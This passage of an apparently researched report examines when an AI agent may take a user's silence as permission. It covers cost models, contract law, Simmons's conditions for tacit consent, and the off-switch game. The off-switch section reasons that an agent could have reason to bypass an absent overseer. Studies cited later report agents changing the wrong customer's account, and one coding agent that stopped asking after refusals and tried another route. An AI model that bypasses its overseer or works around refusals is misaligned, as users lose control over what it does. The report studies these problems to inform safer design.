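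Loftin and colleagues applied this idea to people who train software by rewarding and punishing its actions. Some trainers mostly reward good actions, so their silence suggests a mistake, while others mostly punish bad ones, so their silence suggests the action was right. A learning program that ignores silence loses much of the information from both kinds of trainer, and one that interprets silence the same way for everyone will misread one kind.

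The learner can infer which kind of trainer it has without asking. It can start with a guess about what the trainer wants, based on the explicit rewards and punishments. Given that guess, it estimates a and b by counting how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions. It then uses those estimates to reinterpret the silences and improve its guess, and repeats the process until the guess and the estimates settle.

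The simplest way to get the counts for the coffee assistant would be to ask the manager afterwards. Suppose she looks back over 40 past orders and says she wanted 30 of them. She had answered "yes" to 24 of those 30 and "no" to 4 of the 10 she didn't want, which leaves six unanswered notices in each group. She therefore wanted only half of the orders she was silent about, compared with three quarters of all the orders.

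The method is less reliable for a user's silence, because the user may not have seen the notice. A trainer is normally watching what the learner does, so the trainer's silence is at least a reaction to something she saw. If the assistant mixes the notices a user never opened with those she read and ignored, its estimates of a and b will reflect how busy she was as much as how she tends to respond. It should therefore count the two kinds separately.

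The other weakness is that the most important cases are rare. A manager who dislikes one order in ten gives the assistant about one example a year of how she behaves when she doesn't want the monthly coffee. The assistant could pool data from other users, but if she always says yes out loud, the evidence of that has to come from her. Learning what her silence means may take years of monthly orders, while a single question to her would settle it.

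## When is it worth going ahead without a reply?

Asking the office manager takes a minute of her time and delays the coffee until she answers. If she nearly always says yes, most of those minutes are wasted. Avery Katz, an American law professor, made this point about contracts long before AI agents had timers.

### Katz's argument

*Transaction Costs and the Legal Mechanics of Exchange* (Katz, 1993) asks when the law should treat silence as acceptance. The ordinary rule requires a reply from people who want the deal, while a negative-option rule requires one from people who don't. Replying takes effort, so if acceptance is likely enough, the negative-option rule is more efficient because it requires fewer messages. Katz restates the argument briefly in *When Should an Offer Stick?* (1996).

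Suppose a supplier sends 100 offers and each reply costs $1. If 80 recipients want the deal, the ordinary rule costs $80 because they must reply to accept, while the negative option costs $20 because only the other 20 must reply to decline. If only 30 want it, the ordinary rule is better because it costs $30 instead of $70.

Courts usually defend the ordinary rule that silence is not acceptance by pointing out that people stay silent for many reasons. Katz answers that people's expectations depend partly on the law. If the law had always treated silence as acceptance, careful people would send refusals, and a reasonable person would take silence as agreement. So we can't tell from expectations which rule is better, although switching from a settled rule has its own drawbacks.

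The calculation changes once the offeror adjusts to the rule. Katz notes that a negative option gives the offeror a larger share of the gains, because the offeree pays for refusing. Suppose the coffee is worth $180 to the manager and a reply costs her $1. If she must reply to accept, she will pay up to $179. If she must reply to refuse, she will put up with any price below $181. At $180.90, for example, she loses 90 cents by staying silent and a dollar by replying.

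The effect on the number of offers could matter more. Like the trader who posts 10,000 letters, a supplier under a negative option gains from everyone who forgets to refuse, so he would write even to people who don't drink coffee. The 80% that justified the rule would then fall. Katz (1990), in *The Strategic Structure of Offer and Acceptance*, had already argued for studying contract formation with game theory, which analyses choices that depend on what other people will do.

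Another limit is that the short version of the argument counts only the burden of sending messages and leaves out people who never saw the offer and end up with a contract they didn't want. Ayres (2012) argues in *Regulating Opt-Out* that lawmakers who set the rules for opting out should weigh the burden of opting out, the harm from various errors, and the harm to others. An AI agent's designer needs to weigh at least the same things, and has more freedom than an offeror, because a provider can make silence count with a line of code, which the uncle in *Felthouse* could not do by writing it in his letter.

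### A model for the coffee order

Researchers have long weighed drawbacks like these for software. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Eric Horvitz compared the value of acting without asking with the drawback of interrupting, the value of a conversation and the option of putting the matter off. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) assigns separate penalties to interrupting a user, asking her a question, intruding on her privacy, and doing the wrong thing or having to undo it.

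The model below is this report's own, much simpler one, with invented dollar figures. As before, w is the chance that the manager wants the order, and q is the chance that she objects in time if she doesn't want it. D is the cost to her of delaying an order she wants until she answers, k is the cost of a reply, and H is the harm of an order she didn't want.

If the assistant asks and waits, she replies every time, and the delay matters only for orders she wants. The average cost per order is:

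wD + k

If the assistant notifies her and then acts, the orders she wants cost nothing. An unwanted order costs H if it goes through and k if she stops it:

(1 − w)(1 − q)H + (1 − w)qk

If w = 0.9, D = $5 and k = $1, asking costs 0.9 × $5 + $1 = $5.50 per order, regardless of H. For a manager who often misses notices (q = 0.27), notifying costs 0.073H plus about 3 cents, which is less than asking if H is below about $75. For a manager who usually sees them (q = 0.855), notifying costs 0.0145H plus about 9 cents, which is less than asking if H is below about $373.

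| Average cost per order | Often misses notices | Usually sees them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Notify, then place a $180 order that nobody can return | $13.17 | $2.70 |
| Notify, then place an order that costs $20 to cancel | $1.49 | $0.38 |

The assistant should wait for an answer before placing the non-returnable order if the manager often misses notices, but may go ahead if she usually sees them. It may place the cancellable order either way.

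The cancellable order would be worth placing even if nobody read the notice, because she usually wants it and a mistake costs little. With q at 0, going ahead costs $2 on average, and the limit on H is still $55. Her silence adds almost nothing to the case for placing it, so logging the order as "approved" would give the wrong reason for it.

The limits are very sensitive to w. If the manager wants only half of what the assistant proposes, they drop to about $9 and $42. An assistant whose proposals go through by default may make the same adjustment as the offeror and start suggesting biscuits and mugs, and a 90% record on coffee doesn't show how often the manager wants those.

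D depends partly on when the assistant asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an AI agent that lacks some information and can search for it or ask a person. Asking costs a fixed fee plus the cost of the expected wait, which are much like k and D. When the fee is small, the agent does best to ask immediately and keep searching until the answer comes. The coffee assistant could likewise ask on Monday about an order it must place by Friday. If that reduced D to zero, asking would cost $1 and the limits would fall to about $13 and $63. The assistant should then ask even about the $20 order if the manager often misses notices.

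By contrast, if a coding agent has nothing else to do and a stalled job costs the user $50, the lower limit rises from $75 to about $630.

If a product can detect whether the manager opened the notice, it can do better than either design by going ahead when she opened it and said nothing, and otherwise waiting for her. Suppose, as in the earlier example, she sees 30% of notices in time and objects to nine in ten unwanted orders she sees. For the non-returnable order, the mixed design costs about $4.42, compared with $5.50 for always asking and $13.17 for always going ahead.

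### What the model leaves out

In the model, a manager who has to answer never approves an order she doesn't want. If she instead approves one in ten unwanted orders by mistake, the limits rise to about $87 and $1,200. The advice about the two orders stays the same, but the upper limit more than triples, so $373 is only a rough figure.

The model also leaves out reading time, which makes notices seem to take less time for people who don't read them. A manager who muted the channel spends no time on notices, while one who reads them all saves only the time needed to type a reply.

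The window also has no single right length. A longer window raises q but delays the orders she wants. Suppose that raising q from 0.27 to 0.855 required leaving the notice open until the next morning, with the same $5 delay cost as asking. Notifying her about the non-returnable order would then cost about $7.20, more than asking would. When the delay is the same, notify-then-act saves only replies, as in Katz's argument.

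Notices also compete for the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats that attention as limited. Past her capacity, each extra request uses up attention she will need for a dangerous action, so a system that refers more decisions to her can become less safe. In the model's terms, every notice about coffee slightly lowers q for the notice about the $12,000 espresso machine. Questions have the same effect, which a formula for a single order can't show.

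Errors may also be correlated. If the office closes for August, nobody wants the coffee or reads the notices. The manager might see 95% of notices over the year and still miss all the ones about unwanted orders. Then q is 0, and the non-returnable order costs $18 on average instead of $2.70. For a provider, one faulty update could place the same wrong order for 10,000 offices in an afternoon.

Finally, H covers only the manager's losses. If a cancelled order also costs the supplier $60, the total harm rises from $20 to $80, which is over the limit for a manager who often misses notices. She could agree to bear her own $20, but she can't accept the $60 loss for the supplier, either by staying silent or by saying yes.

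### Would a machine want her to be able to stop it?

The cost model describes the choice from the manager's side. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known paper in AI safety, covers the machine's side, including whether it would leave her able to stop it. The paper models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

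The first theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" assumes a rational human, who lets the robot act unless the action would make her worse off. Waiting for her decision is then never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, because she stops it only when that saves her a loss, and preventing her losses is part of its goal.

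Suppose an order she wants is worth $50 to her, an unwanted one costs her $180, and the probability w that she wants the order is 0.9. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $180, or $27 on average. Switching off is worth nothing. Waiting for a rational, attentive manager is worth $45 on average, because she stops every unwanted order and lets the others through. The off switch is therefore worth $18 to a robot whose only goal is to benefit her.

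The theorem assumes the manager is watching. If she may be absent, the value of waiting depends on whether silence means go ahead or stop. If it means go ahead, the gain from waiting is $18 × q, which is about $15.40 when she usually sees the notice, about $4.90 when she often misses it, and zero when she has muted the channel. If it means stop and the chance to order lapses at 5 pm, a manager who answers only 30% of messages gets $13.50 on average, less than the $27 from acting at once. A robot devoted to her interests would then have a reason to bypass her.

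Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered the extreme case where the human's choice has nothing to do with how good the action is. Waiting then gives the robot an average of the payoffs from acting and switching off, which can't beat the better of the two. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human mistakes, and found that the robot's best move depends on only five statistics.

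The original result also assumes that the human's attention costs nothing. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to this assumption, to the human's rationality, or to the rule that the game is played only once can stop the machine from deferring. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a machine learns a person's preferences by working with her.) In the coffee example, asking costs $5.50 and saves 0.1 × H, so a robot that counted both would ask only if H were above $55. *The Oversight Game* (2025) lets the human choose whether to oversee the machine, and the off-switch game is the special case in which she always does.

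Watching may not be enough if she can't see what the machine sees. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant knows only whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

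| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. Even though she is perfectly rational, her refusals on version 1.0 also block code that would have worked. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new.

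If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average would rise to 2. But a slightly more informative notice isn't guaranteed to give her more control, because Garber and colleagues also prove that adding a limited amount of communication can make the machine defer less often in the best joint strategy. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a similar problem and gives the example of a software agent that has read a codebase and knows of possible failures its supervisor can't see.

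All of these games assume that the machine has the same goal as its user. In most products with timers, a developer sets the default and may have other goals, so the results work better as advice to a well-meaning designer than as a prediction of what the software will do.

### Acting first and undoing later

Ordering the wrong thing cost little in the cancellable case, assuming somebody noticed and cancelled. Suppose instead that the order costs $180, that the office can cancel within 24 hours for $20, and that a manager who doesn't want it has a 27% chance of reacting within an hour and an 85.5% chance within a day.

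If the assistant orders at 4 pm and tells her afterwards, each unwanted order costs $21 if she cancels (the fee and a message) and $180 if she doesn't. The average over all orders is $4.41, compared with $5.50 for asking first and $13.17 for a one-hour objection window with no right to cancel. Combining the window with the right to cancel lowers the average to $3.87, but that 54-cent saving disappears if the hour's delay costs more than 60 cents for each order she wants.

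Act-then-tell does well here because a cancellation period can run for a day while the coffee is on its way, whereas a long objection window delays the work. If cancelling were free, acting first would cost $2.70, the same as a 24-hour objection window that caused no delay. She may also find the result easier to judge than the proposal, just as a programmer can run a finished change but not a planned one. If the change is easy to reverse, a day to undo it is probably worth more to Devin's user than 30 seconds to read the plan.

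Going ahead without a reply only makes sense if the undo works. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts AI agents' actions into those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. Cancelling the coffee for $20 is an example of compensation. In controlled experiments, some of the expected recoveries worked, but merging changes in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, was an exception, and some recoveries depended on the browser.

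The paper concludes that an undo command justifies letting an AI agent act alone only if the agent also has a record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and a recovery method that somebody has checked. The undo must not destroy later work, and the action must not have irreversible effects outside the system. If a colleague spends the morning editing a file that the agent changed overnight, restoring the old version at noon would delete those edits.

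*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an AI agent's working memory from the changes the agent has made in the world. A developer can always roll back the memory by cutting the text that the model reads, but can only sometimes undo the changes. Deleting the coffee order from an assistant's memory therefore might not stop the supplier from sending an invoice.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb that irreversible actions always need approval and reversible ones generally don't. It counts purchases as irreversible, so the assistant would have to ask about every bag of coffee. Under the model, this seems too strict for a cheap order that the office can cancel and the manager nearly always wants. The guide also tells designers to consider an action's cost, how new it is, and how confident the agent is about what the user meant. These factors seem at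 least as useful as a yes-or-no test of reversibility.

Some systems are designed to allow recovery. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes GoEX, a 2024 system that checks an AI agent's actions after they happen and either reverses them or limits the damage they can do. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps and shows them to the user before she approves the action, although the tested version did not simulate everything the action would change. A notice could similarly say how to cancel the order and what cancelling would cost.

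Some actions can't be usefully undone, however good the system's records are. If an assistant emails the office's salary list to a supplier, it can ask the supplier to delete the message, but the supplier may already have read it. The manager's objection to an action like that is useful only if it arrives beforehand.

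## What must an objection window provide before silence can count as permission?

The manager needs a fair chance to object before an act like emailing the salary list. In the 1970s, the political philosopher A. John Simmons asked whether citizens who never say anything about their government have consented to it, and concluded that few have. He used the example of a company board meeting to work out when silence is consent, including what a fair chance to object involves.

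### Any objections?

At the end of a meeting, Chairman Jones announces that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. According to Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". The chairman gains the right to move the meeting, which he does not normally have, and the members must attend.

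Silence has this effect only under five conditions, which Simmons had first published in a 1976 article:

1. It is perfectly clear that consent is at issue, and the silent person is awake and knows it.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting will not have extremely bad consequences for her.

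The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from being unaware of the situation, the procedure or the deadline. The fourth would fail if board tradition required objectors to turn a perfect back handspring. The fifth would fail if Jones were also the local magistrate and sent objectors to prison, but not if a member were merely nervous about him or afraid of losing a lift to the station. Simmons admits that the fifth is open to argument, since one could say instead that a frightened member really does consent but is not bound by it, though she owes nothing on either view.

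Consent in this sense is something a person does, not something she feels. The article summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* describes someone who consents to a plan she dislikes because she is embarrassed to be the only dissenter. Conversely, someone who would have agreed if asked has not yet agreed. A 98% chance that the manager wants the coffee is an estimate of what she feels. It may be a good reason to order the coffee, but it doesn't show that she permitted the order, just as the nephew's private wish to let his uncle have the horse was not enough to sell it.

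Edward, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, thinks Simmons asks for too much. In Edward's *Unintentional Consent*, a board member is daydreaming when the chairman makes his announcement. The member has not consented under Simmons's first condition, but Edward sees nothing odd in telling him later that he didn't object and now has to come. He could have listened, so Edward holds him responsible for his silence. Edward also argues that a person can agree in advance that his silence will count as consent, whatever he intends. Someone might join the board on those terms and then consent to a meeting he never heard about.

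The argument from responsibility works well for a boardroom, because members are there to listen to the chairman. It works less well for the office manager, who has other work at 4 pm and may not know a notice is coming. She is more like a board member whom the chairman addresses through a closed door. But if she has agreed to check the channel every afternoon, she seems much more like the daydreamer.

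### When he ought to have spoken

The old legal maxim *qui tacet consentire videtur* means "he who is silent is taken to agree". The longer version adds *ubi loqui debuit ac potuit*, "when he ought to have spoken and was able to". Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus quotes the long version but advises editors to assume consensus until somebody complains, which is closer to the short version.

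Corral Talciani (2011), in *Qui tacet consentire videtur*, traces the short version of the maxim to rule 43 in a collection of church law from the end of the thirteenth century. Under rule 44, by contrast, a silent person does not confess, though he does not deny either. Dino da Mugello, the jurist behind the list, seems to have generalised from a handful of Roman texts about people who knew what was happening and let it go on. In one of them, a daughter who does not oppose the betrothal her father has arranged counts as agreeing to it, which Simmons's fifth condition might well rule out. Scholars of the period also seem to have held that silence could make someone lose the right to challenge what he had put up with but, with few exceptions, could not place him under a new obligation.

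Thomas More relied on the short version of the maxim at his trial in 1535. The prosecution accused him of staying maliciously silent when his interrogators asked whether the king was head of the Church of England. More replied that, if the maxim was right, his silence confirmed the statute more than it condemned it. Nobody can have thought he approved of the statute, and Corral Talciani is sure that More did not mean to say he did. The prosecution dropped the point and convicted him on other evidence. His defence shows how easily people can use the short version to attribute to a silent man an opinion that everybody knows he doesn't hold.

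Simmons's conditions define when someone is "able to" speak but give little guidance on when they "ought" to. In the boardroom, the duty to speak comes with the job. Trans-Lex ties the maxim to its exceptions for business relationships and trade usage, where someone has a duty to reject an offer. A provider can offer a generous window, a visible deadline and an easy way to say no, but it cannot create a duty for the manager to answer. That duty has to come from something she agreed to, or from past dealings like those in which she drank the coffee and approved the invoices.

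### What the notice has to disclose

Even an attentive manager can object only to what she knows about. Under the three conditions Zhao and colleagues set in November 2026, acting on a doubtful assumption is "licensed" if every claim the act rests on is settled, resolved or disclosed before the user loses the chance to object.

One claim behind the coffee order is that the office is running out. The assistant *settles* this claim if it checks a stock list that covers every cupboard and finds 1 kg left. It *resolves* the claim if it asks the manager whether there is coffee anywhere else and she says no or tells it to order anyway. It *discloses* the claim if it places an order she can still cancel and tells her, "I couldn't check the basement storeroom." The original 4 pm message gives the quantity, price and time but doesn't mention the basement. If the assistant hasn't checked the basement,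 her silence after that message doesn't count as permission, however long the window was.

Zhao and colleagues found that AI agents checked some claims much better than others. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the record shows one item in it. Among 27 older agents that reliably acted when such a claim was true, the average agent went ahead in 28% of runs when the record contradicted the user, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. In other tasks, the user asked for a cancellation and said there was only one matching reservation, although a count showed two. That claim raised the cancellation rate among 18 older agents from 65% to 78%. The agents seem to have checked the user's claims about the record in front of them but trusted her claims about other records. An assistant like that would look in the tin if she said it was empty,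 but it might not look for a colleague's order if she said nobody else had placed one.

Sometimes an AI agent has no sign that it may be making a mistake, so it has no doubt to disclose in its notice. In 87 tasks set in a simulated shop, researchers added a double, a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one asking for help. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match. When the double came first, 13 older agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was. Two of the newest models still did so in about one conversation in five. A notice that read "I'll cancel your order" would have given even a careful customer no reason to object. When the researchers made the tool require a street address before returning any account, the wrong changes stopped, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared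 with 66% when there was no double. This fix relies on customers knowing their street address and giving it truthfully, but it doesn't depend on anyone reading a notice.

The definition has a gap for irreversible acts. Disclosure requires that someone can still undo the act, as in the example of a cancellation that the agent has already made. Zhao and colleagues also cite the veto as a precedent, and a warning an hour before a final act gives much the same chance to object, so it would be strange to exclude such warnings. But read strictly, the definition would require the assistant to check every claim or ask before placing an order that nobody can return. The definition also has a gap where someone is sent a notice but doesn't see it. A notice in a muted channel may satisfy the definition, but it fails Simmons's first condition.

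### Three windows

The products described earlier have three quite different objection windows: 30 seconds for a plan in Devin, 60 seconds for a question in Claude Code's July release, and 24 hours to cancel an Auto Buy order on Amazon.

| Simmons's condition | Devin's plan, 30 seconds | Claude Code's question, 60 seconds | Auto Buy, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is at issue | Only if she is watching and knows the default | No, because earlier questions had waited | Yes, since she ticked a box for it |
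| Definite and reasonable time | Definite, but too short for a long plan | Definite, but enough only for simple preferences | Yes |
| Knows when it ends | Only if she knows the setting | Only in the last 20 seconds | Yes, if she read the terms |
| Can object easily | Yes, if she is there | Yes, if she is there | Yes |
| Does not suffer badly for objecting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three meet the last two conditions, which the designer controls completely. Stopping Devin, for example, takes a click and loses a few minutes. Their failures are all among the first three conditions, which depend on what the user knows and where she is.

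Devin's window can work for a user who chose the delay, stays at her desk and gets a short plan. If she starts the task and goes to lunch, the window fails the first condition, though the program's record will look the same either way. She still authorised the software change by asking for it, but her silence adds no permission for anything in the plan that she did not ask for.

Claude Code's question failed most clearly, more because of inadequate notice than because the window was too short. Sixty seconds with an announcement and a visible countdown would have met the third condition and perhaps the first, but would still have been too short for a question about which database holds the real customer data.

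Auto Buy does best, but it also relies least on her silence, because she has already said yes and the 24 hours only let her take that back.

A designer could improve the first two with the mixed design that was cheapest for the non-returnable coffee, starting the clock only when the user opens the notice. The window would still have to give the user enough time to understand the notice after opening it.

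### Eight seconds to approve

A short timer can distort consent even when silence never counts as yes. In 2021 Amazon let developers of Alexa "skills" (apps for its voice assistant) ask for personal data during a conversation. In Amazon's sample, a ride-hailing skill requested the user's name, location and mobile number, and Alexa told the user to say "I approve" or "no". If the user said nothing, Alexa by default asked again after eight seconds.

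*Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) argued that Alexa's spoken permission requests put users under pressure to say yes. Users had to answer quickly or hear the question again, and refusing would probably end the conversation after they had explained where they wanted to go. The sample request took around twenty seconds to speak and still left out who had made the skill. Users could not tell by listening whether Alexa or the skill was talking. They could give permission by voice but had to open a phone app to withdraw it.

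Seymour and colleagues argued from earlier research and data protection law and ran no experiment with users, but their argument exposes a gap in Simmons's list. Losing a taxi booking is hardly an extreme consequence, so the fifth condition is satisfied, yet many people would approve just to get the taxi. Seymour and colleagues suggested removing the time limit and having the assistant check weeks or months later whether users still agree. The second idea would suit a coffee assistant with a standing instruction, since her answer in January may not hold in July.

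### Should a timeout stop the AI agent?

Some writers think silence should never count as permission. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, written for builders of the program that carries out a model's requests, Joshi (2026) considers three ways to handle an unanswered request for approval. The program can refuse it after a time limit, wait, or wait and send one reminder. Joshi does not include going ahead, because the rule is that the program never answers a request automatically. This advice comes from building one such program and trying ten others, so it is more a builder's judgement than a measured result. The 2026 textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly has the AI agent pause, notify the user and resume when she approves.

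*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that when an AI agent fills in a value the user never supplied, it turns missing information into a decision made on her behalf. The paper recommends a "commitment pause" before any binding or high-impact act, in which the agent prepares everything, states exactly what it will change, and asks for approval. A generic "are you sure?", by contrast, invites a click without telling her what she is approving.

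Defenders of the timer reply that unattended work needs some default, and that people don't scrutinize the prompts that would replace the timer much anyway. The best evidence for the second point is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The third first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

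The group that set rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, this group approved 133 of 199 (67%), compared with 40% for the group that decided everything case by case.

Some of those approvals were probably sincere. The agent asked 31 people about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. Nobody had requested the call, but it may have struck them as helpful. People who had chosen "never" for a kind of action saw no prompt for it, so those who did see one were probably more willing. Nothing real was at stake, either. Even so, 17 of 23 people let the agent read private messages when the task gave it no reason to.

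This is strong evidence that prompts protect people less than they expect, but weaker evidence for counting silence as permission. Participants in Yan's experiment still refused 66 of the 199 actions. If the agent had announced its actions and gone ahead on silence, someone would have had to notice and object in time to stop each of those 66. The evidence does support asking less often and saving the questions for actions where a refusal matters.

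The argument about unattended work is stronger, but recent system designs have weakened it. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an AI agent that needs approval is told that its request is pending. It can work on something else, and the system later resumes the stored request unchanged. *SemaClaw* (2026) similarly keeps the session intact through a delay of any length and lets the user change the request as well as approve or refuse it. A coding agent with a question at 1 am can therefore write tests until morning, but if all the remaining work depends on the answer, it still has to stop, and a night's work is lost. Storing the exact request also protects only against changes by the agent. If a manager approves a $180 order at 9 am but the supplier raised the price to $210 overnight, the assistant should ask again.

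### Between waiting and going ahead

The simplest compromise is a timer that the user switches on herself. Simmons writes that his five conditions need not hold if the person somehow confirms that she means her silence as consent. Someone who turns on a five-minute timer has confirmed this in advance, and Edward's argument would extend her consent to notices she never sees. The Postbank judgment shows that this consent would not cover every kind of act, so the setting should list the kinds it covers. Most users may leave the timer off. When Yan's participants were offered a way to settle decisions beforehand, they chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules. The AI agent would go on stalling for users who leave the timer off, but they would have chosen that themselves.

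A longer window gives people more time to object, but it doesn't ensure that they see the notice. Three days' notice to someone on a two-week holiday is no better than an hour's notice to someone in a meeting if neither sees it before the window closes.

A third approach lets work continue but records that no one replied. *AutoSwarm* (2026) deals with AI agents that wait for one another. When a wait expires, the question stays on record as unresolved, later steps still mark the result as missing, and it never counts as accepted. A supervising agent then gets the original question and decides whether to ask again, hand the job to another agent or drop the requirement. A coffee assistant could do the same, with almost no extra work, by logging "no reply, assumed the usual blend" instead of "approved". The manager who opened the log in June would see five unanswered notices, and the assistant's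 developers could not mistake them for five approvals.

The most popular compromise is to wait for approval only before risky or irreversible acts. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for AI agents on long scientific projects that can be set to pre-approve nothing, a named set of decisions, or everything. Even the last setting never automatically approves a high-risk confirmation or a permission request. An answer counts only if it matches one of the choices offered, because misreading an ambiguous reply about an irreversible act does far more damage than asking twice. The system can also check whether anyone is there to answer a question, and if nobody is, the agent stops spending money instead of waiting forever.

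Somebody still has to decide which acts are risky. *Designing for Doubt* would have the company set this by policy for each tool, so that the model does not guess it from the wording of a request. That is a lot of sorting when there are hundreds of tools from different makers. Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one kind of act, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that did it and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. The test used deliberately hard tools, so the error rates might be lower with an ordinary set. A system that waits only for risky acts would still let some of them through unnoticed.

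### What users want a permission to settle

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. They studied requests that wait for an answer, not ones that proceed when a timer runs out, but the replies suggest what a good notice would contain.

The practitioners cared whether an act fitted the job they had given. In the survey, 67% were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task. One interviewee had given an AI agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not intended. The practitioners also cared whether they could recover. An interviewee who was wary of deletions relied on backups, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request say whether and how the user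 can undo the act. The practitioners also wanted to be able to check afterwards what the agent had done, and 58% asked for lasting logs.

About 48% of the volunteers said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, the true figures are probably worse. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that a tool should not treat them as a wish to have the same decision made automatically next time. If they are right, a tool has even less reason to treat silence that way.

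One interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask first, refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let a user say whether she is rejecting one step or the whole approach. An objection window needs this as much as a permission prompt does. If the manager answers "no" at 4:20 to 10 kg of coffee for $180, and the assistant announces 9 kg for $165 at 4:30, she has to object again. If the announcements continue and she misses one because she is in a meeting, her silence will count as permission.
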